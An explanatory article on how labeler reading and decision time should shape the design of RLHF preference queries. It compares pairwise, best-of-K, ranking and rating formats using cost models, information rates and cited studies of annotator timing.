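# How the cost of reading context should shape preference queries

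## What a preference query asks of a labeler

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognize good work but nobody can write a formula for it, such as summarizing a text, writing a short story, or making a simulated robot do a backflip. The person who judges is called the labeler, though some projects give this job to another model, an AI judge. Each request for a judgment is a preference query, which consists of a context, two or more responses to it from an AI system, and a question about which response is better. The context is whatever the labeler must understand before judging.

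A labeler has to understand the context before choosing between responses. That may take a minute or an hour, while the choice itself may take seconds. People who design preference data collections control a good part of this time, because they decide how many responses to show for each context, what form of answer to ask for and how much text to show.

### One query in full

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe 64,832 comparisons they collected at OpenAI. Labelers read Reddit posts and compared short summaries of them. One randomly chosen query starts with a pets forum post of about 270 words titled "What do you use for flea control?"

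The writer has tried Frontline, Advantage and several other treatments, and none has killed the fleas. Other pet owners in the area report the same. Comfortis does work, and the writer's dogs have taken it for about a year without trouble, but the writer has read of severe reactions in other dogs. Baths with dish soap kill the fleas on the dog but don't prevent new ones. The writer is a vet's assistant, but the vet recommends Frontline and won't listen. The writer asks whether Comfortis does serious harm and what other owners use, particularly in San Diego.

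The two summaries are 33 words each. According to Summary A, fleas are developing resistance to most products "(including Comfortis)", and the writer wants something long-lasting that won't harm the dogs and would like to hear from people who have tried the listed products. According to Summary B, nothing has worked, the writer wants something that lasts, and Comfortis is "not a long term solution". Summary B ends with a request for experience with flea control or information on Comfortis.

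Summary A gets Comfortis backwards, since Comfortis is the only product the fleas have not resisted. Summary B is also wrong, because something has worked, and it leaves out the worry about safety, but it keeps the question about Comfortis, which is most of why the writer posted. Someone who saw only the summaries might well pick A because it reads smoothly. To weigh the errors, a labeler has to read the post carefully, and the post is eight times as long as either 33-word summary.

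### Where the answer goes

The labeler's answer becomes training data for a reward model, which takes a context and one response and returns a single number as the response's score. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model to output the score, then train it so that its scores predict the labelers' choices.

The score can then stand in for the labeler. In reinforcement learning, the AI system writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries, far more than their labelers could have read. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

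A reward model can also select among responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and delivers the one with the highest score, while rejection sampling trains the system further on the highest-scoring responses. Other methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the preference pairs. The labeler does the same task for all of these methods.

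Labelers' answers have wide effects, so mistakes in them do too. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed a system too hard toward high scores, labelers liked its summaries less and less, until the scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. A designer who saves labeler time by accepting careless reading may end up with the same problem.

### Four query formats

Suppose the system has written two more summaries of the flea post, C and D. A designer can now ask for four kinds of answer.

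In a pairwise comparison, a labeler sees two summaries and picks the better one. Many projects also ask the labeler how much better it is. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale of confidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, used six grades, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and a seventh option for pairs in which neither response is valid.

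In a best-of-K choice, the labeler sees K responses, here all four, and picks only the best one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) collected its data this way with K = 4, partly to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses.

In a ranking query, the labeler puts all K responses in order. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt.

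With separate ratings, the labeler grades each response on a fixed scale without comparing it to the others. In one part of their evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Under their rubric, a summary that contradicts the post on a substantial point scores 4 for accuracy, so summary A would score about 4 for its mistake about Comfortis, however well it reads.

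### From answers to scores

Labelers disagree, and any rule for turning their answers into scores has to allow for that. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately chose a hard example, a post about a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary misstates her worry, and the other is accurate but misses the point of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

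The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as a matter of chance governed by the scores. Write s(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))]

The probability that a labeler picks A depends on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The four-to-three split over the wedding dress corresponds to a lead of about 0.29. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the modern pattern for preference queries, using short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. It compares the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

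Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the labelers' answers. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeler picks A and 1.31 when the labeler picks B. In the second case, training shifts the model's parameters to narrow the gap between the scores.

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to both flea summaries doesn't change it, so a comparison can show that B is better than A but not that B is good. The formula also assumes that a large enough gap makes the answer nearly certain, which overestimates how reliable tired labelers are. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

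The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to more than two responses. The probability that A is the labeler's choice among four is

P(A is best) = exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B) + exp s(C) + exp s(D)]

For a ranking, the model imagines the labeler picking the best of the four, setting it aside, picking the best of the remaining three, and so on. The probability of the whole order is the product of those choices:

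P(A, then B, then C, then D) = exp s(A) / [exp s(A) + exp s(B) + exp s(C) + exp s(D)] × exp s(B) / [exp s(B) + exp s(C) + exp s(D)] × exp s(C) / [exp s(C) + exp s(D)]

If the four responses have scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, A comes first 53% of the time and this exact order occurs 16% of the time. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a 4% chance. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

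Another way to use a ranking is to break it into pairs. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues did this and applied Bradley-Terry to every pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Both converge on the right scores as data accumulates, but the full ranking formula estimates them with less random error, so splitting into pairs loses a little of the information the labeler provided.

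### The time a query takes

A simple model of labeler time has three costs. The context cost, c, is the number of seconds a labeler needs to understand the context. The response cost, r, is the seconds needed to read one response. The decision cost, d, is the seconds needed to settle one comparison once everything has been read. For a query with K responses, in which the labeler makes n comparisons mentally, the total is

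T = c + K·r + n·d

The number n depends on the format and somewhat on the labeler. A pair takes one comparison. A labeler can find the best of K responses in K − 1 comparisons by checking each new response against the current favorite. Fully ranking four summaries takes six comparisons if the labeler compares every pair, and at most five if they insert each summary into an already sorted list. Rating K responses on a single scale takes one judgment per response, so n = K is a fair count.

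For the flea post, we can assume c = 60 seconds, r = 10 and d = 10. These are round figures for illustration, though a minute is a plausible time for reading 270 words.

| Format | K | n | Time (seconds) | Pairs the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 130 | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 5 | 150 | 6 |
| Ratings of four, one scale | 4 | 4 | 140 | up to 6, fewer with ties |

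Showing four summaries together saves time. Sending out all six pairs as separate queries, far enough apart that the labeler had to reread everything each time, would take 540 seconds, against 150 for the ranking. Reading the post once instead of six times saves 300 seconds, and reading each summary once instead of three times saves another 80. Sorting also makes one comparison unnecessary, which saves the remaining 10.

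But six pairs from one ranking give less information than six pairs from six posts. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. All six pairs also depend on one person's reading of one post. Ouyang and colleagues found such pairs so correlated that they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in training to stop the reward model from overfitting.

How much there is to save depends on the context. One of the sample prompts in Ouyang and colleagues reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which takes about three seconds to read. At the other end, a labeler may need twenty minutes with a long document, or with the transcript of an AI agent that has spent hours on a programming task. Holding r and d at 10 seconds:

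| Context | c (seconds) | Six separate pairs | One ranking of four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line question | 3 | 198 | 93 | 2.1 |
| Flea post | 60 | 540 | 150 | 3.6 |
| Long transcript | 1,200 | 7,380 | 1,290 | 5.7 |

The ratio cannot exceed six, the number of pairs. With a one-line question, most of the saving comes from not rereading the responses, while with the transcript, nearly all of it comes from not rereading the context.

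Contexts in real preference datasets are getting longer. The average context in Wang and colleagues' dataset is 2,638 characters long, up from 711 in its predecessor, while the average response grew only from 1,483 characters to 1,695. Context length also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 3,579 characters, larger than the mean, even with a cap of 2,000 words. Three to five people judged each sample independently, so each context had to be read at least three times.

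Human attention of this kind is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. At 90 seconds a pair, their 64,832 comparisons would take about 1,600 hours, about 1,100 of them spent reading posts. Their labelers also had extra work, because they first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post. According to Lambert, as of 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Developers have moved much of the work to AI judges for that reason, but they still buy human judgments, often from specialists and for the harder material, where the contexts tend to be long.

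## Measuring how long labelers spend reading and judging

The flea example used assumed times of 60 seconds for the post, 10 for each summary and 10 for each comparison. A designer should replace these with measurements from a small pilot, because how a project measures labeler effort can change which design looks best.

People who label text for linguistics ran into this problem long before RLHF. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) studied ways to choose which sentences a person should label next. The usual methods assumed that every sentence takes the same effort, although some take much longer than others. The researchers used a model based on a user study to estimate the hours each sentence would take, and found that the best selection method depended on how they measured effort. They reached 96.5% accuracy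 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically labeled text, with 77% fewer hours of labeling than random selection needed.

Preference queries vary more in reading time than sentences do. Counting pairs gives the same weight to a comparison after a three-second question as to one after a twenty-minute transcript.

### What to log

The interface has to record what the labeler was doing and when. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one that would serve as a template. They logged 32 professional annotators to find out whether a language model could imitate individual labelers. The screen showed the conversation on the left, two responses at the upper right and a three-point scale at the lower right. The software recorded each mouse movement, click, scroll and pause with its time and, for most of these, its panel. It also logged when new text appeared and when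 the labeler chose a rating.

The event for new text is the most useful one for estimating c. If the responses stay hidden until the labeler clicks to open them, the time before that click is mostly spent on the context. After the click, labelers usually keep looking at the two summaries while deciding between them, so the time on the response panels includes both reading and deciding. Panel times therefore give a decent estimate of c, but they overestimate r and underestimate d.

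Recorded times also include breaks, such as when a labeler answers the phone or makes coffee. He and colleagues removed every pause longer than 30 seconds. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, left out whole items whose times lay more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the median. Both rules are reasonable for items of similar length, but they can discard real reading time when contexts are long. At a fifth of a second per word, a labeler takes 50 seconds to read a screen of 250 words, possibly without touching the mouse, and a 30-second rule would delete that reading as a break. An outlier rule applied to items of mixed lengths would remove the longest contexts first. It is safer to set the pause limit according to how much text is on the screen, and to look for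 outliers only among queries of similar length.

The remaining times will still be skewed, because a few items take far longer than the rest. In the helpfulness half of the data from He and colleagues, the mean time per judgment was 57.4 seconds and the median was 47. The mean is the right figure for budgeting. It gives a total of 33 hours for the 2,100 judgments, which the median would underestimate at 27.

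### Separating the three costs

A regression can estimate all three costs at once from total times. It needs the number of words in the context (W), the number of words in all the responses together (L) and the number of comparisons (n):

T = a + β·W + γ·L + n·d

Here β is the number of seconds per word of context, γ is the number of seconds per word of response, and a is the overhead, in seconds, of loading the page and clicking. The labeler incurs this overhead and reads the context once per query, so c = a + β·W, where W is the number of words of context. The time per response, r, is γ times the number of words in one response.

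For the regression to work, the pilot has to vary context length, response length and K separately. If every query is a pair, n is always 1, and the regression can't separate d from the overhead. If K varies but all responses have the same length, L and n rise together, and the regression can't distinguish slow reading from slow deciding. Natural data rarely has the necessary variation, since long prompts tend to get long answers.

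The following pilot is invented. Labelers always pick the best response, so n = K − 1, and each row is the average of 100 queries.

| Query type | Context words | K | Words per response | n | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 270 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 90 |
| Short context | 90 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 54 |
| Long responses | 270 | 2 | 66 | 1 | 110 |
| Four responses | 270 | 4 | 33 | 3 | 130 |

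With numbers this tidy, subtraction gives the same answer as a regression:

- The baseline has 180 more words of context than the short-context queries and takes 36 seconds longer, so β is 0.2 seconds per word.
- The long responses add 66 words in total and 20 seconds, so γ is 0.3 seconds per word and a 33-word summary takes r = 10 seconds.
- The queries with four responses contain 132 words of response, exactly as many as the queries with long responses. They take 20 seconds more and involve two more comparisons, so d = 10 seconds.
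- Taking two summaries and one comparison off the baseline leaves c = 60 seconds, of which 54 are reading and 6 are overhead.

The estimates are rougher than they look. Suppose individual times within each row have a standard deviation of 40 seconds. Each row's mean then has a standard error of 4 seconds, and subtracting one mean from another combines their errors, giving c = 60 ± 8.5, r = 10 ± 2.8 and d = 10 ± 2.8 seconds. Within two standard errors, d could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 seconds. The range is this wide because d is a short time estimated from the difference between two large totals, and the problem gets worse as contexts get longer. A designer who cares about d should therefore measure it on queries with short contexts.

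Part of the spread comes from differences between people. When Ringger, Carmen and colleagues measured the cost of labeling text in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, they deliberately included annotators of various skill levels and backgrounds. In a preference pilot, every labeler should answer queries of every type, in random order and after some practice. Otherwise, if a slow labeler happens to get the long posts, those posts will seem to take longer than they typically do. With this design, the regression can also include a speed for each labeler.

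It's also worth holding back one query type to test the formula. With the invented figures, the formula predicts 60 + 60 + 50 = 170 seconds for six summaries of the flea post. If labelers finish in 130 seconds, they are probably skimming the later summaries, and the formula shouldn't be trusted at K = 6. The four rows in the table take under eleven hours of labeler time, which is small compared with a collection of a thousand hours or more.

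### One minute or seven

Published timings are scarce, and those that exist differ widely. Labelers in He and colleagues' study averaged a little under a minute per judgment, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They read conversations of three to five turns from a public Anthropic dataset. He and colleagues limited the length to keep the mental load down.

CH-Wang and colleagues timed a plain comparison of two responses at 419 seconds, more than seven times as long as in He and colleagues' study. Their material was much more demanding. Labelers read long, dense answers to questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and a language model had written the questions to be challenging. Both studies asked labelers to compare two responses, though He and colleagues also let them answer that neither was better. Even when tasks are this similar, a designer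 can learn very little about the time per comparison in one project from the time in another.

In the full version of that study's task, labelers also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in each response and ticked boxes to give their reasons. This took 455 seconds, only 36 more than the plain comparison. On average, labelers marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four boxes for each passage, so the extra time comes to less than a second per box. That is too little time to find and describe the passages from scratch, so labelers must already have been noticing most of them in order to compare the responses. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly explain that the plain comparison already required careful reading of a hard question and two long answers, along with some unspoken reasoning about them.

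Labelers seem to spend most of the seven minutes understanding the material, and answering another question about it takes little extra time while it is fresh. The two totals don't separate time spent reading the context from time spent reading the responses, so measuring that split requires panel times or a regression. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from four labelers and 277 annotated responses.

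Extra questions can also take a long time to answer. After making their judgments, the labelers in the study by He and colleagues watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, assessed the responses and reached a verdict. The explanations took 275 seconds per item for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, about five times as long as the judgments. Talking is slower than ticking boxes, and the labelers first had to refamiliarize themselves with each conversation. A designer who wants reasons as well as choices should probably ask for them in the same sitting, in a form that takes a few clicks.

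### Where labelers look

The formula for T assumes that labelers read the context once, read each response once and then decide. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. Their dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 preference queries from the helpfulness part of the same Anthropic dataset, each judged by three people. They recruited 300 participants online and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten queries. All the text on the screen was blurred until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the path of the mouse showed what each person read, in what order and for how long. Eye-tracking gives similar information but requires people to come to a laboratory.

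De Langis and colleagues counted a section as re-read if someone left it and later came back for at least a second. Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which looks like a final check before answering. In about 18% of trials, people went back and forth between the two responses. The similarity of the responses did not affect how often people re-read them.

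Labelers sometimes go back to the context, so the time they spend on it is not quite fixed. If going back to the flea post takes 15 seconds and happens in a quarter of queries, it adds about 4 seconds to the average pair, which is negligible. With more responses, labelers have more occasions to go back, so some of the time spent on context will grow with K. Logs should therefore record the first reading of the context and later visits separately.

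Participants also left a good deal unread. De Langis and colleagues measured coverage as the share of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 59% for prompts and 55% for responses. Some gaps are expected, since readers pass quickly over words like "the", but people rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response and skipped more toward the end, especially in the response they rejected. Many had apparently decided partway through. The second hundred words of a response may therefore take less time than the first hundred, in which case a regression that uses a single figure for seconds per word will overestimate the time spent on long responses.

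The link between reading and agreement is less straightforward. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the responses was more common among people who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word of response, compared with 315 for those who agreed. Coverage was nearly the same in both groups, at 57% and 58%.

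These results don't show that making people re-read would raise agreement, because nobody was assigned to re-read and a close call can cause both hesitation and disagreement. People who skipped more words did not disagree more, which is somewhat reassuring, but two people can skip the same error at the end of a response and still agree. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, a remedy aimed at skimming more generally.

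The reading speeds are 180 to 190 words per minute, close to the 0.3 seconds per word in the invented pilot. Ordinary reading is probably faster, since several people who tried the interface complained that the mouse slowed them down.

PreferRead is less informative about long contexts. De Langis and colleagues left out every item above the 90th percentile in length, to spare participants very long texts. The remaining prompts averaged 84 words, and the longest had 231, which is shorter than the flea post. On average, the prompt made up less than a quarter of the text in a query. A labeler who needs a fact from an 84-word prompt can glance back at it. With a fifty-page document, the labeler has to remember the fact or search for it, so re-reading could be rarer or take much longer, but this would have to be tested.

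In *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data*, Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues (2010) tracked annotators' eye movements as they labeled pieces of text, and varied how much of the surrounding text was visible and how difficult the language was. Showing the full text made little difference, except where the meaning was especially complex. Difficult meaning was also much harder for annotators than difficult grammar. Tomanek and colleagues called their data preliminary, and labeling a phrase is a narrower job than judging a summary, which can fail because of any sentence in the post. Still, the exception for complex meaning suggests that the time a context takes probably depends on how much of it the decision requires, which word count measures only roughly. A pilot can check this by comparing times for posts of equal length and different difficulty.

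### Why a slow answer may not be a hard one

Once a project has logged its labelers' times, it might be able to use them to find the difficult queries. Psychologists have found that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. If the same held for preference queries, the time spent on each answer would indicate how difficult the choice was, without any extra work from labelers.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to the comparisons that labelers answered faster. To account for differences in reading speed and text length, it compares times only within the same labeler and among texts of similar length. The method worked well in simulations, where the researchers had generated the response times to follow preference strength.

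It failed with real labelers. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each judged by four people. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of unfamiliar material.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 52.6 |
| Choices, plus strength in random order | 47.7 |
| Choices, plus strength inferred from response time | 47.2 |
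| Choices, plus strength inferred from agreement among the four labelers | 55.6 |

Using response times to estimate preference strength worked no better than using random numbers, and worse than ignoring strength altogether. This is partly because response time was much more closely related to text length than to agreement. For a typical labeler, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length. Its correlation with how strongly the four labelers agreed was only −0.05 across the whole dataset and −0.08 within a typical labeler's answers.

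We would expect this from the formula for T, because difficulty mostly affects d, which is a small part of the total. If a close call doubles the decision time for a pair of flea summaries from 10 seconds to 20, the total rises from 90 seconds to 100. Another 50 words in the post would add the same amount. With a twenty-minute transcript, ten extra seconds would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in reading time.

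Length doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because comparing only texts of similar length didn't fix the method. MultiPref's labelers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and write justifications, and the recorded times included all of that. Kaufmann and colleagues think response times might still work with a simpler task. The results from de Langis and colleagues weakly support this, since people who disagreed read about 7% more slowly. In a related negative result from He and colleagues, giving a language model the detailed interaction logs of individual labelers made its predictions of those labelers' choices slightly worse on average.

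To find out which queries are hard, a project should have several people answer a sample of them and measure how often they agree. If it has to use time instead, the best candidate is the time between opening the last response and answering, on queries with short contexts and no further questions. Total time is still the right measure of what a query costs.

### What a price per pair hides

Many projects have no data on labeler time because they buy labels by the piece. In an example from Tencent, *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotation cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three people judging each pair. Each prompt had nine responses, which make 36 pairs. The paper puts the cost at about ¥150 per prompt, although 36 pairs at the full price would come to ¥227. Either way, the calculation multiplies a price per pair, as though each pair were a separate job.

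At the flea post's reading and judging times, 36 separate pairs would take one labeler 54 minutes. Ranking all nine summaries together would take about six minutes, with 60 seconds for the post, 90 for the summaries and at most 210 for the 21 comparisons needed to insert each summary into a sorted list. This optimistically assumes that comparisons still take 10 seconds each with nine summaries on the screen. On that assumption, nine summaries take about four times as long as two, but at a fixed price per pair they cost 36 times as much. A designer looking only at the invoices would conclude that showing more responses per prompt saves nothing, because the savings would go to whoever does the labeling.

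A flat price per pair distorts incentives in the other direction when context lengths vary. Suppose a project pays $0.50 per pair, which comes to $20 an hour for flea posts. A pair that depends on a twenty-minute transcript takes 1,230 seconds, so a labeler who reads the transcript properly earns less than $1.50 an hour. Labelers will avoid those queries or, if they can't, skim them. de Langis and colleagues also paid a flat rate, but they made workloads comparable by choosing each participant's ten queries so that the average length was between 300 and 350 words. This only works when no single item is extremely long.

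Counting pairs can also make a method look better than it is. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each passage highlighted as disliked, and each rewrite gave another training pair. An item yielded 10.4 pairs on average instead of one, which makes the method more than nine times as fast per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, because some kinds may be less useful for training than others.

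It is better to pay labelers for the time the fitted model predicts than for the time on the clock, since this doesn't reward anyone for being slow. At $20 an hour, a pair of flea summaries would pay $0.50, a ranking of four $0.83 and a pair based on the long transcript $6.83. A designer can also use the predictions to find which queries are likely to teach the reward model most per second of labeler time.

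## Choosing between pairs, best-of-several, rankings and ratings

A second of labeler time can yield several times as much in one query format as in another. To compare formats, a designer has to know what an answer is worth as well as how long it takes. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, divide one by the other:

information rate = expected information from the answer / expected time to give it

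Information is measured in bits, and the rate in bits per second. An answer carries one bit if it settles a question with two equally likely outcomes, and two bits if there were four.

### The most an answer can carry

If labelers never make mistakes and every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, the information in an answer, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A comparison of two responses has two possible answers, so it gives 1 bit. A best-of-K choice has K possible answers, so it gives log2(K) bits, or 2 bits for four responses. A ranking of K responses has K! possible orders, so it gives log2(K!) bits, or 4.58 bits for the 24 orders of four responses. These figures are upper limits, since real answers carry less information.

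The flea summaries were very short. A more typical case has responses of about 100 words, which take r = 30 seconds each to read at the pilot's speed. The value of d is still 10. The context is either a post of about 570 words (c = 120) or a one-line question (c = 5). As before, choosing the best of four responses takes three comparisons and ranking them takes five.

| Format | Ceiling (bits) | Seconds, c = 120 | Bits per second | Seconds, c = 5 | Bits per second |
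|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 190 | 0.0053 | 75 | 0.0133 |
| Best of four | 2 | 270 | 0.0074 | 155 | 0.0129 |
| Ranking of four | 4.58 | 290 | 0.0158 | 175 | 0.0262 |

With the long post, the best-of-four choice yields 41% more per second than the pair. With the one-line question, it yields 3% less. Setting the two rates equal gives the break-even point:

2 / (c + 4r + 3d) = 1 / (c + 2r + d), so c = d

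The time spent reading responses doesn't affect whether pairs or four-way choices are more efficient, because a four-way choice has twice as many responses to read and yields twice as many bits. If labelers made no mistakes, choosing from four would yield more bits per hour than choosing from two whenever reading the context took longer than deciding one comparison.

The ranking leads in both cases. A labeler who picks the best of four has read everything and made three comparisons, but reports only the winner. Completing the ranking takes two more comparisons, which add 2.58 bits in 20 seconds. That is 0.13 bits per second, about eight times the ranking's average rate with the long post.

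### What noise takes away

Some of the uncertainty about an answer comes from not knowing which response is better, and some comes from the labeler's own inconsistency. Only the first kind contributes to the information we gain, so the expected information is the uncertainty about the answer before asking, minus the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew the scores. For a labeler who answers at random, the two are equal and the answer provides no information.

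Suppose the four responses have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the designer doesn't know which response has which score. The labeler follows the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, so the better of two neighbors wins 73% of the time. In a four-way choice, the labeler picks the four responses with probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Those probabilities leave 1.37 bits of uncertainty, so the answer carries 2 − 1.37 = 0.63 bits. The same calculation for the other formats, averaging over all possible pairs, gives:

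| Format | Bits with noise | Bits per second, c = 120 | Bits per second, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.36 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| Best of four | 0.63 | 0.0023 | 0.0041 |
| Ranking of four | 1.40 | 0.0048 | 0.0080 |

Every format loses about two thirds of its maximum, and ranking still does best. Choosing the best of four now beats comparing a pair only if the context takes more than about 34 seconds to read, instead of 10.

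More noise raises that threshold further. When the responses are so similar that answers are close to random, a best-of-K choice gives 2(K − 1)/K times as much information as a pair. That is 1.5 times for four responses and less than twice for any K. The threshold for the four-way choice becomes 2r + 3d, or 90 seconds here. Longer responses now raise the threshold, because the labeler reads twice as many responses as in a pair for only 1.5 times the information.

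*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a similar result for a learner that repeatedly picks a set of items, sees which one wins and tries to find the best item overall. If the learner sees only the winners, the number of queries it needs grows at the same rate for large sets as for pairs. It needs fewer queries if it also sees the order of the top few items in each set. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends the result about winners to ranking all the items. These proofs ignore constant factors, so they are compatible with a gain of 1.5 times. They also count queries rather than seconds. When reading the context takes up most of a query's time, even 1.5 times the information is worth a slightly longer query.

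### Where the four-way choice came from

The argument for showing four options to spread out the effort of reading goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who used the format for two kinds of task. In one, labelers read an excerpt from a novel and chose the most positive or most vivid continuation. In the other, they read a Reddit post or news article and chose the best summary.

To check quality, 5% of queries went to five labelers each. Two of the researchers also answered 100 of these queries for each of two tasks. The table shows how often two people picked the same response out of four.

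| Who answered | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These rates look worse than they are. Raw agreement rates from different formats can't be compared directly, because a choice among four offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two. In the example with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two labelers would agree on the best of four 48% of the time, but on 72% of pairs of the same responses. The 46% for summaries is about what we should expect from people who agree on 70% of pairs.

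The researchers' higher agreement suggests that better labeling could have helped a lot. In the same model, 61% agreement corresponds to gaps of 1.4 points between neighboring responses instead of one. A four-way answer would then carry 0.97 bits instead of 0.63, an increase of about half. In the noisy example with the long post, switching from pairs to four-way choices gives only 24% more information per second, so training labelers well may help more than changing the format.

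The argument about reading time also fits one task better than the other. The novel excerpts were 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or roughly 25 to 50 words. At the pilot's speeds, c would be 11 to 16 seconds and each continuation would take about 5 more. With the same noise as in the example, a four-way choice beats a pair only if the context takes at least about 19 seconds to read, so it probably saved no time on this task. For the summaries, which took about 15 seconds each, the threshold is about 25 seconds. A 100-word post is enough to reach it, and the posts were up to 500 tokens long.

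### Timing people on single words

The times in these examples come from a formula. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured how long people actually took in a task where a system learns whether words are positive, like "healthy", or negative, like "scary". In one format, people chose the most positive word in a list and labeled it positive or negative. In the other, they ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended.

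The study had 101 participants, recruited online in the UK and the US. Each answered 20 queries of each kind, with lists of two to eight words, plus some very easy check questions. After the checks, 83 people's answers remained for choosing and only 63 people's for ranking. People evidently found the ranking task easier to get wrong, and the ranking times come from the more careful participants. For a list of K words, the fitted times in seconds were:

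choosing: 4.01 + 0.63K
ranking: −0.32 + 4.41K

People took 6.5 seconds to choose from four words and 17.3 seconds to rank them. Individual times varied widely, and the number of words explained only 11% of the variance for choosing and 37% for ranking. Still, ranking took about 11 seconds longer than choosing, so the 20 seconds assumed for ranking four longer responses is not obviously too low.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then simulated the learning, drawing answers from existing crowdsourced word ratings. Multiplying the number of queries by the time for each one gives a very different picture from the number of queries alone:

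| Query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Choose from four and label the choice | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the positive ones | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking needs 85% fewer queries than labeling but only 42% less time. Choosing from four is slightly faster than ranking. In all three rows, the system picked informative words to ask about.

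The best list length also depends on the format. For choosing, the estimated information rate peaked at three words, and ten-word lists gave the system more information per query but less per second. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered, though nobody had timed lists of more than eight. Selecting queries by information rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues changed the timing model, as a different interface might, the best query became a choice between two words. A designer who follows their advice without measuring response times could therefore choose the wrong format as well as the wrong length.

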